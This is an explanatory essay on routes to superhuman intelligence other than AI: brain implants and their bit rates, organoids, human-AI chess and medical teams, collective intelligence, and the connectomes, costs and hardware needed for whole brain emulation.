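Other companies are at earlier stages. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone in words she chose herself. Chinese regulators have approved an implant made by NeuraCle, the only one they had approved by July 2026, according to *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车”* (钱, 2026).

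### Comparing speeds in bits per second

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one square out of 1,024 equally likely squares therefore conveys 10 bits. A letter in an English sentence conveys only about one bit, because readers can often guess what comes next. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) use this figure in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, where they estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. With five characters to a word, the conversion is

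$$\text{bits per second}=\frac{\text{words per minute}\times 5\times 1}{60}=\frac{\text{words per minute}}{12}$$

So a fast typist who types 120 words a minute produces 10 bits per second. The table applies the same formula to other ways of handling words. The speeds for conversation and reading are typical values, and the last row depends on an assumption explained below.

| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
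|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted typing (best of two users) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Implant, attempted speech (Harrell's average) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Implant, attempted speech (Neuralink, first week) | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 150 | 12.5 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |
| Language model | 4,500 | 375 |

Suppose the language model writes 100 tokens a second. A token is a word or a piece of one, and averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the model writes 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. By the formula, that is 375 bits per second, or 37.5 times Zheng and Meister's figure for human behaviour. The model writes as many words in one second as Neuralink's participant said in a minute. A person would need about 19 minutes to read one minute of its output, so raising the implant to the speed of normal conversation would leave most of the gap.

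Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help people who had lost their speech after a stroke. The trials suggest he far overestimated the rate needed, because Harrell holds conversations and does his job at about five bits per second.

Companies often quote higher numbers, but they measure them differently. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several Neuralink users have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people typically achieve with a mouse. In 2017, three people with an earlier implant reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. This is progress in cursor control, but the tests treat every target as equally likely, so the results don't convert into words. Paradromics' *Think Fast* gives more than 200 bits per second for its implant and about 40 for transcribed speech, over three times the value in the table. Estimates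 for speech vary with how much they subtract for the predictability of language. Paradromics took its measurement before its human trials began, so the 200 bits per second describe what the hardware can pick up, not how fast a person can communicate through it.

### Is the connection the bottleneck?

In his 2014 book, Bostrom gave three reasons to expect little from implants as a route to superintelligence. The first is that surgery is dangerous. Implants can cause bleeding, infection, scarring and brain damage. A person who can't speak may reasonably take those risks, but a healthy person has much less reason to.

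The eyes also already give the brain a fast input. Bostrom put the capacity of the human retina at nearly 10 million bits per second, about ten times Vinge's estimate for a link into the optic nerve, and the brain has a large visual system to interpret the signal. A screen uses the eyes and the visual system without surgery, and it is easy to upgrade.

His most important reason was that people can only understand things so fast. At one bit per character, a link carrying a million bits per second could deliver 200,000 words every second, roughly the length of *Moby-Dick*. Nobody could understand a novel that fast. A computer also couldn't simply copy the knowledge into a brain, because each brain stores what it knows in its own way.

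Musk usually answers that output is the slow part. People take in a whole scene at a glance but have to reply by typing or talking. After Neuralink's second operation in 2024, he predicted that implants would beat the existing record for bits per second "by orders of magnitude" within years. He is right that output is slower than vision, but this doesn't show that people have much more to send.

Zheng and Meister found information rates near 10 bits per second even in tasks where the hands barely matter, which suggests that the hands don't set the limit. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, a champion studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and the champion absorbs about 12 bits per second. These figures leave out automatic processes such as keeping one's balance, which involve far more information. An implant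 might be able to read some of that information, but the information would be little help in solving a problem.

Harrell's trial supports the same conclusion. He produced close to two million words in the 3,800 hours he had the system on. At his average speed, that many words would take roughly 600 hours, or about a sixth of the time. He spent some of the rest moving the cursor and presumably a good deal of it reading, listening and thinking, none of which a faster speech decoder would have shortened.

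According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, has raised $252 million to develop an ultrasound interface intended to reach much more of the brain than electrodes do. Today's electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain and detect only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres, with a resolution of about 100 microns, though a cube of human cortex that size still contains a few dozen neurons. Merge therefore wants to add proteins that would make neural activity easier for ultrasound to detect.

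The company has not shown a working device. Getting the proteins into neurons would probably require gene therapy, and no existing therapy can spread widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, a co-founder, expects the work to take many years. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives a more modest reason for wanting such a device, which is that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express what they want. A device could well be useful in this way without making anyone more intelligent.

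Sumner Norman, another founder, argues that restoring abilities and adding new ones "live on a continuum", because the same technology can do both. This seems right for the hardware, since a device that reads a paralysed person's brain could also read a healthy person's. But a speech implant relies on skills its user learned in childhood, and no brain has learned to exchange thoughts with a computer. If the computer did the thinking and passed on only its conclusions, the user would be in much the same position as someone reading them on a screen. To overcome Bostrom's objection, the added hardware would have to take part in the thinking itself, perhaps in the way the two halves of the brain work together, but nobody yet knows what signals it would need to exchange with the brain.

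### Adding lab-grown brain tissue

A brain might work more easily with living tissue than with electronics, because neurons can grow connections to one another. Researchers can already grow brain organoids, which are small clusters of brain cells made from stem cells. In September 2026, a team led by Sergiu Pașca at Stanford University reported that human organoids transplanted into mice took up more of the skull than in earlier experiments and formed working neural networks. *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before* (Cara, 2026) describes the purpose as studying neurological disorders, not making the mice more intelligent.

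Neuralink received a US patent in November 2026 for an interface that combines neurons with electronics. In the design that Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes, a laboratory would grow neurons and a surgeon would lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would send signals back. This could avoid some of the damage that electrode threads cause by pushing brain tissue aside, but a patent doesn't show that the device works in people.

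Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argues that implants alone would not let people keep up with AI. In his model, a person's brain has a processing capacity $\Phi_H$, and a machine can add as much capacity as engineers can build. But the person must understand a decision to consent to it, and the brain cannot exchange information with the machine faster than the brain can process it. $\Phi_H$ therefore limits the decisions that are really the person's own, however powerful the machine becomes. Bostrom makes a similar point about understanding. An organoid would raise the limit, because Kitamura counts it as part of the brain. He also assumes that larger organoids pose a greater risk to the person's sense of identity, so he favours combining a smaller organoid with a machine.

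The model is not based on experiments, and its main conclusion holds only if extra tissue adds usable capacity without limit. Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's. New tissue would also need a blood supply, useful connections and some kind of training. Surgeons have put lab-grown neurons into people with Parkinson's disease, but only to replace cells that the disease had killed. No one has tested in humans whether adding brain tissue raises intelligence.

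## Teams of people and machines, networks and organisations

People can also join forces with computers without surgery, by dividing the work. On this view, the team is the more intelligent system, even though its human member is no cleverer. Chess has the longest record of such teams. For some years, players with computers beat computers playing alone, but the advantage shrank until tournament results could no longer show it. Experiments on other tasks, published up to 2023, found that a person and an AI system together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

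Large groups of people clearly achieve things that no member could achieve alone. It is harder to say whether a group or a network could also be a mind.

### The team as the thinker

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He once spent hours converting six sets of measurements into a comparable form, and then only seconds seeing what they meant. He proposed that computers take over this kind of work while people set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and deal with very unlikely events.

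If a computer instantly did the 85%, Licklider would finish his work 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast, and no faster computer could improve on that. He got the figure by studying only himself, and he hoped he wasn't typical. He also expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines would eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much military thinking alone before 1980. That left about fifteen years to use the partnership, though Licklider added that it might be "10 or 500".

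In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) attributed amplified intelligence to the whole system of a person and the language, tools and methods they have learned to use. He did not expect the person's native intelligence to change. One of his examples was a writing machine that could copy lines from old drafts. A writer who can rearrange text easily can put ideas down in any order and so keep track of a more complicated argument. Engelbart wanted to begin with tools for programmers, who could then build the next tools faster.

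*AI as IA* points out that a calculator gives its user the right answer without improving the user's mathematics. Engelbart would agree, but he treats a person and their tools as one unit, so he would say that the user and calculator together have become better at mathematics.

Vinge also treats the person and machine as one unit. He claims that amplification is an easier route than pure AI because half of the system already exists. His reasoning applies only to which route gets past human level first. Engineers can't easily upgrade the human half, so a team could take an early lead and later lose it to a machine working alone.

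### What a team has to beat

Let $H$ be the score of the person alone, $A$ the score of the machine alone and $T$ the score of the team. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes two results that people often confuse:

$$\text{augmentation: } T>H\qquad\qquad \text{synergy: } T>\max(H,A)$$

If a person scores 60, a machine 90 and the two together 80, the machine has helped the person a great deal, but it would do better alone. The team shows augmentation because it beats the person alone. To show synergy, it would also have to beat the machine alone, and only then would it count as a superior mind in its own right. Many studies never test the machine alone, so they can show augmentation but not synergy.

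### Chess teams from 2005 to 2026

Vinge suggested in 1993 that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers. A series of online "freestyle" tournaments did so between 2005 and 2008, letting entrants use any help they liked. Six of the eight quarter-finalists at the first one were titled players with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). Hydra, a specialised chess machine with up to 32 processors, did not reach the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) names the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs with ratings far below master level, who used three computers. The former world champion Garry Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines. He concluded, in a passage reproduced in *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), that a weak player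 with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one.

Two years later, human help already made no visible difference to an entrant's chance of reaching the final. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the 112 entrants in the sixth tournament let their engines (chess programs) play unaided. Five of the ten who qualified for the final had done the same. An engine running on 32 processors came first.

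Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gives the best direct comparison of human-machine teams with engines playing alone. After 18 of 29 rounds, the teams had played 96 games against these engines, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13. They scored 55.7%, but they had White, who moves first, more often. With equal colours they would have scored about 54.4%, an advantage of roughly 30 points on chess's Elo rating scale. This is a small edge, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven in 37 decisive games about one time in ten. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine on powerful hardware, and the teams only broke even against it, with 4 wins, 4 losses and 22 draws. Synergy means beating the best available machine, so the teams had arguably lost that synergy by then.

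The evidence on move quality is also mixed. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to check 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the move the engine rated best, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

People mainly added a sense of where the engine was wrong. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes a game in which the engines of the time recommended castling, because it kept him a pawn ahead. He saw that castling would let his opponent block the position and draw, so he made a rook move instead, which led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the engines to find. People also decided how long to analyse each line, and chose between engines when their recommendations differed. But they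 used up clock time and sometimes made obvious mistakes.

Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. He thinks that engines based on neural networks, which became dominant in the early 2020s, removed most of these opportunities. The results support him. The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87% of games in the 28th final ended in draws. One of Edwards's two wins in the 32nd came from an opponent's clerical error, and The Spectator counted only one ordinary decisive result among 120 games. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 games in the 33rd final ended in draws and the other 10 had a winner only because one player died. Ten people shared the title. By August 2026, according to Tani's report for that year, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all in draws.

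People may still add something to an engine's play despite these draws. Chess probably ends in a draw when both sides play well, so a player who improved on the engine's moves might still be unable to win. People may also have useful knowledge that nobody knows how to apply. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) built simulated teams from a program that imitates human players and an engine that taught itself, and found a high potential for synergy "in principle". To use that potential, a team needs to know when to trust its weaker member. Otherwise, a person who overrules a much stronger engine will usually make things worse.

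### Experiments outside chess

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for synergy in many kinds of work. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

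| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| – tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |
| – where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| – where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

Teams of people and machines typically did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two was stronger alone. Results were significantly better for creative tasks than for decisions, but creative tasks supplied only about a tenth of the results, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

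Two of the experiments suggest why it mattered whether the people or the AI did better alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. If the two partners' mistakes on the reviews were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time, which would mean the team often chose the wrong answer when one partner had the right one. The people classifying birds presumably knew enough to tell when the AI was mistaken, while those judging reviews, who did barely better than chance, did not.

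These experiments mostly used systems that are now obsolete, but two trials from 2025 tested language models. In one, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with their usual resources, but only about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the doctors added nothing measurable to its performance.

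*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reports a worse outcome among the general public. Given a full description of a medical case, language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Among 1,298 people who worked through such cases, those who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than those without them. Users left out important details and overlooked correct suggestions. A model that asked better questions might avoid much of this miscommunication.

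In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Coding systems have improved so much since then that the figure is only of historical interest. The trial also could not test for synergy, because no AI worked alone in it.

The last two rows of the table matter most for the future. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more teams will fall into the group where adding a person lowered the score, unless people learn to leave decisions on those tasks to the machine.

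### What groups can do

Engelbart's argument doesn't require a computer, since a committee with good methods is also an organised system. Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups have a general ability, like the *g* Spearman found in individuals. For *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), they gave varied tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and in the first of the two studies a single factor explained 43% of the variation. The members' intelligence predicted this factor only weakly. Groups did better when members shared the conversation evenly and were good at reading emotions from faces.

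Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and even turn-taking did not help. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) later pooled data on 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and found that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. The factor probably exists, but researchers still dispute its causes. It also ranks groups only against other groups, so a high score does not show that a group can outdo its best member.

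Some groups can answer questions more accurately than their individual members. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistake, which is one reason chess teams liked to consult several engines.

Markets combine knowledge that is spread across many people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a tin shortage. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know what caused the shortage. Scientists divide up work that is too large for one lifetime. For example, a 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors. Firms keep complicated procedures going after the people who designed them have left.

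Groups have to coordinate, which gets harder as they grow. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Even in freestyle chess, Nickel found that teams of helpers were hard to organise and lost time to internal discussion. Hierarchies and prices reduce how much people talk, but they also limit what members learn from each other. Better software could make coordination easier, and groups of only AI agents could exchange information much faster.

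### Could a network be a mind?

In Vinge's second route, large computer networks and their users might "wake up". He thought the internet was the most promising case, and proposed designing rules of procedure that would treat a working group as a single "combination organism".

Engelbart's account of intelligence gives this some support. He looked for its source in a computer and found only simpler parts at every level, so he concluded that intelligence depends on how the parts are organised. A single neuron is not intelligent either. If organisation is all that matters, there is no obvious reason the parts could not be people.

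The internet has no goals of its own, and no process turns everything its users know into one decision. More connections alone wouldn't change this. A company is closer to being an agent, because it has objectives and can act on them, though it thinks slowly and its abilities are uneven.

"Waking up" also suggests consciousness, and philosophers disagree about whether a large group could have it. Ned Block imagined the population of China passing radio messages to reproduce the workings of one mind, and doubted that the result would feel anything. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that anyone who thinks consciousness is purely physical should take seriously the possibility that the United States is conscious. A network could direct technology without being conscious, but it would need aims and a way of acting on them. At present, networks get both from the people and organisations that use them.

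### When people have nothing to add

The comparison between team and machine can also be used to define superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues considered but decided against a definition of ASI that, in the notation above, requires $T$ to be about equal to $A$ even when the team includes a large group of people.

They think this could be a much higher standard than the one they adopted. A system might beat tens of thousands of experts and still benefit from an occasional human suggestion. If people kept finding ways to contribute, the system would have to improve much further to meet the definition.

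In the doctors' trial, the doctors added nothing measurable to GPT-4's performance, yet GPT-4 was not a superintelligence. A team can fail to improve on its machine, even when the machine makes many mistakes, because the people don't know which answers are wrong. The definition therefore has to assume that people contribute as well as they possibly can, and it has to cover nearly all tasks. Chess engines may already meet the first requirement in correspondence chess, but they don't meet it in other tasks.

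Even a system that met it in full would leave people to set the goals, one of the jobs Licklider gave them. He expected people to do this "at least in the early years". One of the AI achievements that Genewein and colleagues list, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, answered a question that mathematicians had posed.

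## Copying a human brain into a computer

Bostrom thought whole brain emulation was the only route besides AI that could lead to full superintelligence. It would start from a copy of a person's brain, though philosophers dispute whether the result would still be a human mind.

Nobody has emulated any brain, not even that of a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers have complete wiring maps for worms and fruit flies, and models based on these maps reproduce a few behaviours. They have imaged only about a millionth of one human brain in enough detail to map its wiring. An optimistic forecast puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s.

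### The diary test

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation also reproduces the internal steps that lead to those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail.

A language model trained on a person's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report having no memory of it. More training on the diary wouldn't help the language model, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

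Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that an emulation needs at least four things: a map of the connections between neurons, some of the brain's other cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all four.

### From a living brain to a running model

The work starts with recording neurons' activity, because the later steps destroy the brain. Researchers either insert electrodes or give the neurons a protein that glows when they are active and film the glow through a microscope. The recordings show how neurons behave, and researchers later use them to test the model.

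Next, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice. People then look for places where the software has split one neuron in two or joined two together. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them.

A connectome doesn't show what a neuron does with the signals it receives, so modellers give each one an equation. One of the simplest is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model:

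$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=-(u-u_{\text{rest}})+R\,I(t)$$

Here $u$ is the neuron's voltage, $I$ is the current arriving from other neurons, $R$ is the neuron's electrical resistance, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to its resting value. When $u$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Modellers have to estimate these values, and the strength of every connection, from recordings or the neuron's structure. Finally, they connect the model to a body, usually a virtual one, so that the model's actions affect what it senses next.

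| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Wiring mapped | Best recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 (whole body) | Complete, in about ten animals | About 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Part of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ (0.2%), partly checked | 1 million (1.4%) |
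| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ (about a millionth), mostly unchecked | About 100 with one probe |

Recording neural activity is the hardest step to scale. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single neurons in a living mouse only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In the recording of a million mouse neurons, the microscope took two images a second, far too few to catch individual pulses. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a human brain.

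A human emulation would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure. There is some evidence that this can work. In one part of the mouse cortex, the size of a synapse (the junction between two neurons) reliably predicts its strength. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules at a synapse, but a newer method, expansion microscopy, can show some of them. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that expands it as much as twentyfold, so that synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and use dyes to mark particular proteins.

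### The cost of scanning a human brain

The first worm connectome took 15 years and cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map them for $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

Most of the money goes on checking the software's work. Checking a single neuron from a mouse's cortex can take 40 hours because its branches are long and fine. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that made checking 84 times faster on good images, which would reduce 40 hours to about half an hour. This has greatly lowered forecasts of cost and time. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion in checking alone and take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks that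 about $100 million and five years could be enough. He estimates that the first human connectome would cost around $100 billion at current equipment prices, and later ones tens of billions.

Even if checking were free, someone would still have to image the tissue. With electron microscopes, about 30,000 machines would need ten years, or 300,000 microscope-years. In 2025 a team using expansion microscopy imaged 0.001 mm³ of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. One microscope working without a break at that speed would cover 1.35 mm³ a year, and a human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million mm³:

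$$\frac{1{,}200{,}000}{1.35}\approx 890{,}000\ \text{microscope-years}$$

Another light microscope already collects data about 56 times faster, but its images are too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with the finer resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, the microscopes for a one-year scan would cost $3 billion to $4 billion. Several rounds of staining for different proteins would multiply the time or the number of microscopes.

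The images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Compression could reduce this by a factor of up to 128. The more serious risk is that researchers find out afterwards that the scan missed a molecule that matters, when the brain no longer exists and can't be scanned again. A sensible programme would test the whole process on mice first.

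### What worm and fly models can do

Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm's nervous system since 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that could crawl, but its body sent no information back to its nervous system. BAAIWorm (2024) added that feedback. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in great detail and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm moving towards an attractive chemical. It can't learn and doesn't reproduce the worm's other behaviours.

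Fruit flies are harder to map but have given better results. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of checking. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the simple equation above to turn this map into a working model, tuning only the overall strength of a synapse. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Across feeding and grooming, 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments on real flies.

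This is impressive for a model with so little tuning, and it suggests that the wiring alone carries a lot of information. But the tests covered two simple behaviours whose circuits biologists already knew well. The model's neurons stay silent unless stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also couldn't fly, court a mate or learn.

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, gave this model a virtual body. A co-founder presented the result as a complete emulation of a fly's brain, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In the company's video, the virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats.

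Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more modest project, a simulated fly body connected to a model of a fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory input to the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than a thousand. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these few neurons should affect movement, such as turning speed. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, then moves the legs. The simulation also includes a model of the visual system, but it has little effect on the fly's behavior.

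Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly can walk realistically when its body is connected to a worm's connectome. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they trained a network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. Realistic walking therefore doesn't show that the brain model is right. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy".

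The criticism applies less to feeding and grooming, since the earlier model had predicted those responses without a body or any training in how to move. A fair test would replace the fly's wiring with random connections and see which behaviours remained. Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to run this test.

Later maps could replace some of Eon's hand-made connections. In June 2026 another team published a fly connectome that links the nervous system to the rest of the body. It suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In September, Google and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map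 to date. It covers about 166,000 neurons, including about 33,000 in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's model has no nerve cord. The map does not reproduce behaviour, but modellers can now use it to trace a command from the brain to the neurons that move the legs.

In work published in 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain and covered about five minutes of brain time. The team had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from brain scans a million times too coarse to show single cells. By the definition above, the model was a simulation, and it reproduced far less of a human's behaviour than the fly model did of a fly's.

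### How much biological detail is enough

Neuroscientists disagree about what an emulation can leave out. The simplest neuron models need 4 to 40 calculations per millisecond of simulated brain activity. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane, can need more than a thousand. Modellers can also divide each neuron into many compartments or, in principle, track individual molecules.

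Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimates that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how detailed the emulation is. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, can perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, which is more than the lower estimate. The peak speed of computing hardware has roughly tripled every two years, and at that rate it would reach the upper estimate in about 50 years.

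The fly model is the best evidence for the low end, since it made good predictions with very simple neurons. Experiments on the worm are evidence against the low end. Researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Worms have more than 300 neuropeptides, a type of signalling molecule, and no worm model includes them. Worms may rely on such signals more than most animals do, so leaving them out might matter less in models of other animals.

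More detail doesn't guarantee a better model. The Blue Brain Project modeled 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex in great detail, but without a connectome, it placed connections mostly where branches came close together. Yves Frégnac objected that this made the wiring only statistically realistic. Detailed models also have more values to estimate, and different combinations of values can produce the same activity, so a model might match every recording and still go wrong in a new situation.

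The obvious way to settle the dispute is to build very detailed models of small animals, remove one feature at a time and see what stops working. A brain never responds in exactly the same way twice, so the roadmap also suggested counting an emulation as successful if its responses differ from the original brain's no more than that brain's own responses differ from one trial to the next.

### Why learning is harder to copy than wiring

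Most large brain models keep the strength of every connection fixed. An artificial neural network can work this way because its developers usually train it first and use it afterwards, but a brain's synapses change while it works. Some changes last seconds and others hours or longer, and over days neurons grow new connections and lose old ones.

A person copied with frozen connections might be able to follow a conversation, because activity circulating in the network can hold information for a short time. But they would not remember it afterwards, so they could never learn a new colleague's name or build on the previous day's work. A faster computer would not fix this, because they would also forget sooner.

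To let the emulation learn, modellers need rules for how each synapse changes. Under the best-known rule, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. But this rule fails to predict what happens when neurons fire in rapid bursts. Researchers mostly worked out such rules under artificial laboratory conditions, and nobody knows how well the rules describe a brain in everyday life.

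Researchers can map a brain's wiring from one dead brain, but to find the learning rules, which describe how synapses change, they must see the same synapse before and after it changes. The microscopes that show synapses in full detail work only on preserved tissue, which no longer changes. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs also affect learning, through chemical processes that simple rules leave out. If the rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might behave normally at first and then gradually become less like the original person, somewhat as people change under long-term medication.

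One way to find the rules by which neurons learn would be to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, preserve them at different moments and measure what has changed. At $100 a measurement, a million measurements would cost $100 million and 100 million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows which is closer to the number an emulation needs. Researchers might have to find the rules only once, though, because they are probably much the same in everyone. Each new person would still need a new scan.

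### Faster minds and more of them

An exact emulation would be no more intelligent than the person it copied. It could become superhuman by running faster, which Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, or by working alongside many copies of itself, which he calls collective superintelligence.

Both depend on the hardware, and the main constraint is memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. If each needs 16 bytes, and one Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, then

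$$\text{chips}=\frac{1.7\times10^{14}\times16}{8\times10^{10}}=34{,}000$$

Learning requires more data for each synapse, which raises the number of chips to about 40,000 even if the software stores some values less precisely. If leaving out the weakest synapses turned out to be harmless, doing so might reduce the number to 10,000. Schons gives 20,000 chips for a model with very simple neurons. These numbers are for software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would require several hundred thousand chips, because moving the data would take so long.

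At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation also wouldn't be very fast. Each step of the simulation covers 100 microseconds of brain time, and with moderately detailed neurons the calculations for one step would take about 11 microseconds. Even if the chips communicated instantly, the emulation could run at most nine times faster than a person, and five times is more realistic.

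An emulation running ten thousand times faster than a human, as in Bostrom's example, would need very different hardware. Each step would have to finish in 10 nanoseconds, during which light travels three metres. If the chips had to exchange signals at every step, they would have to fit within that distance. A much simpler model of the brain would make this easier, but whether one is possible depends on how much detail an emulation needs.

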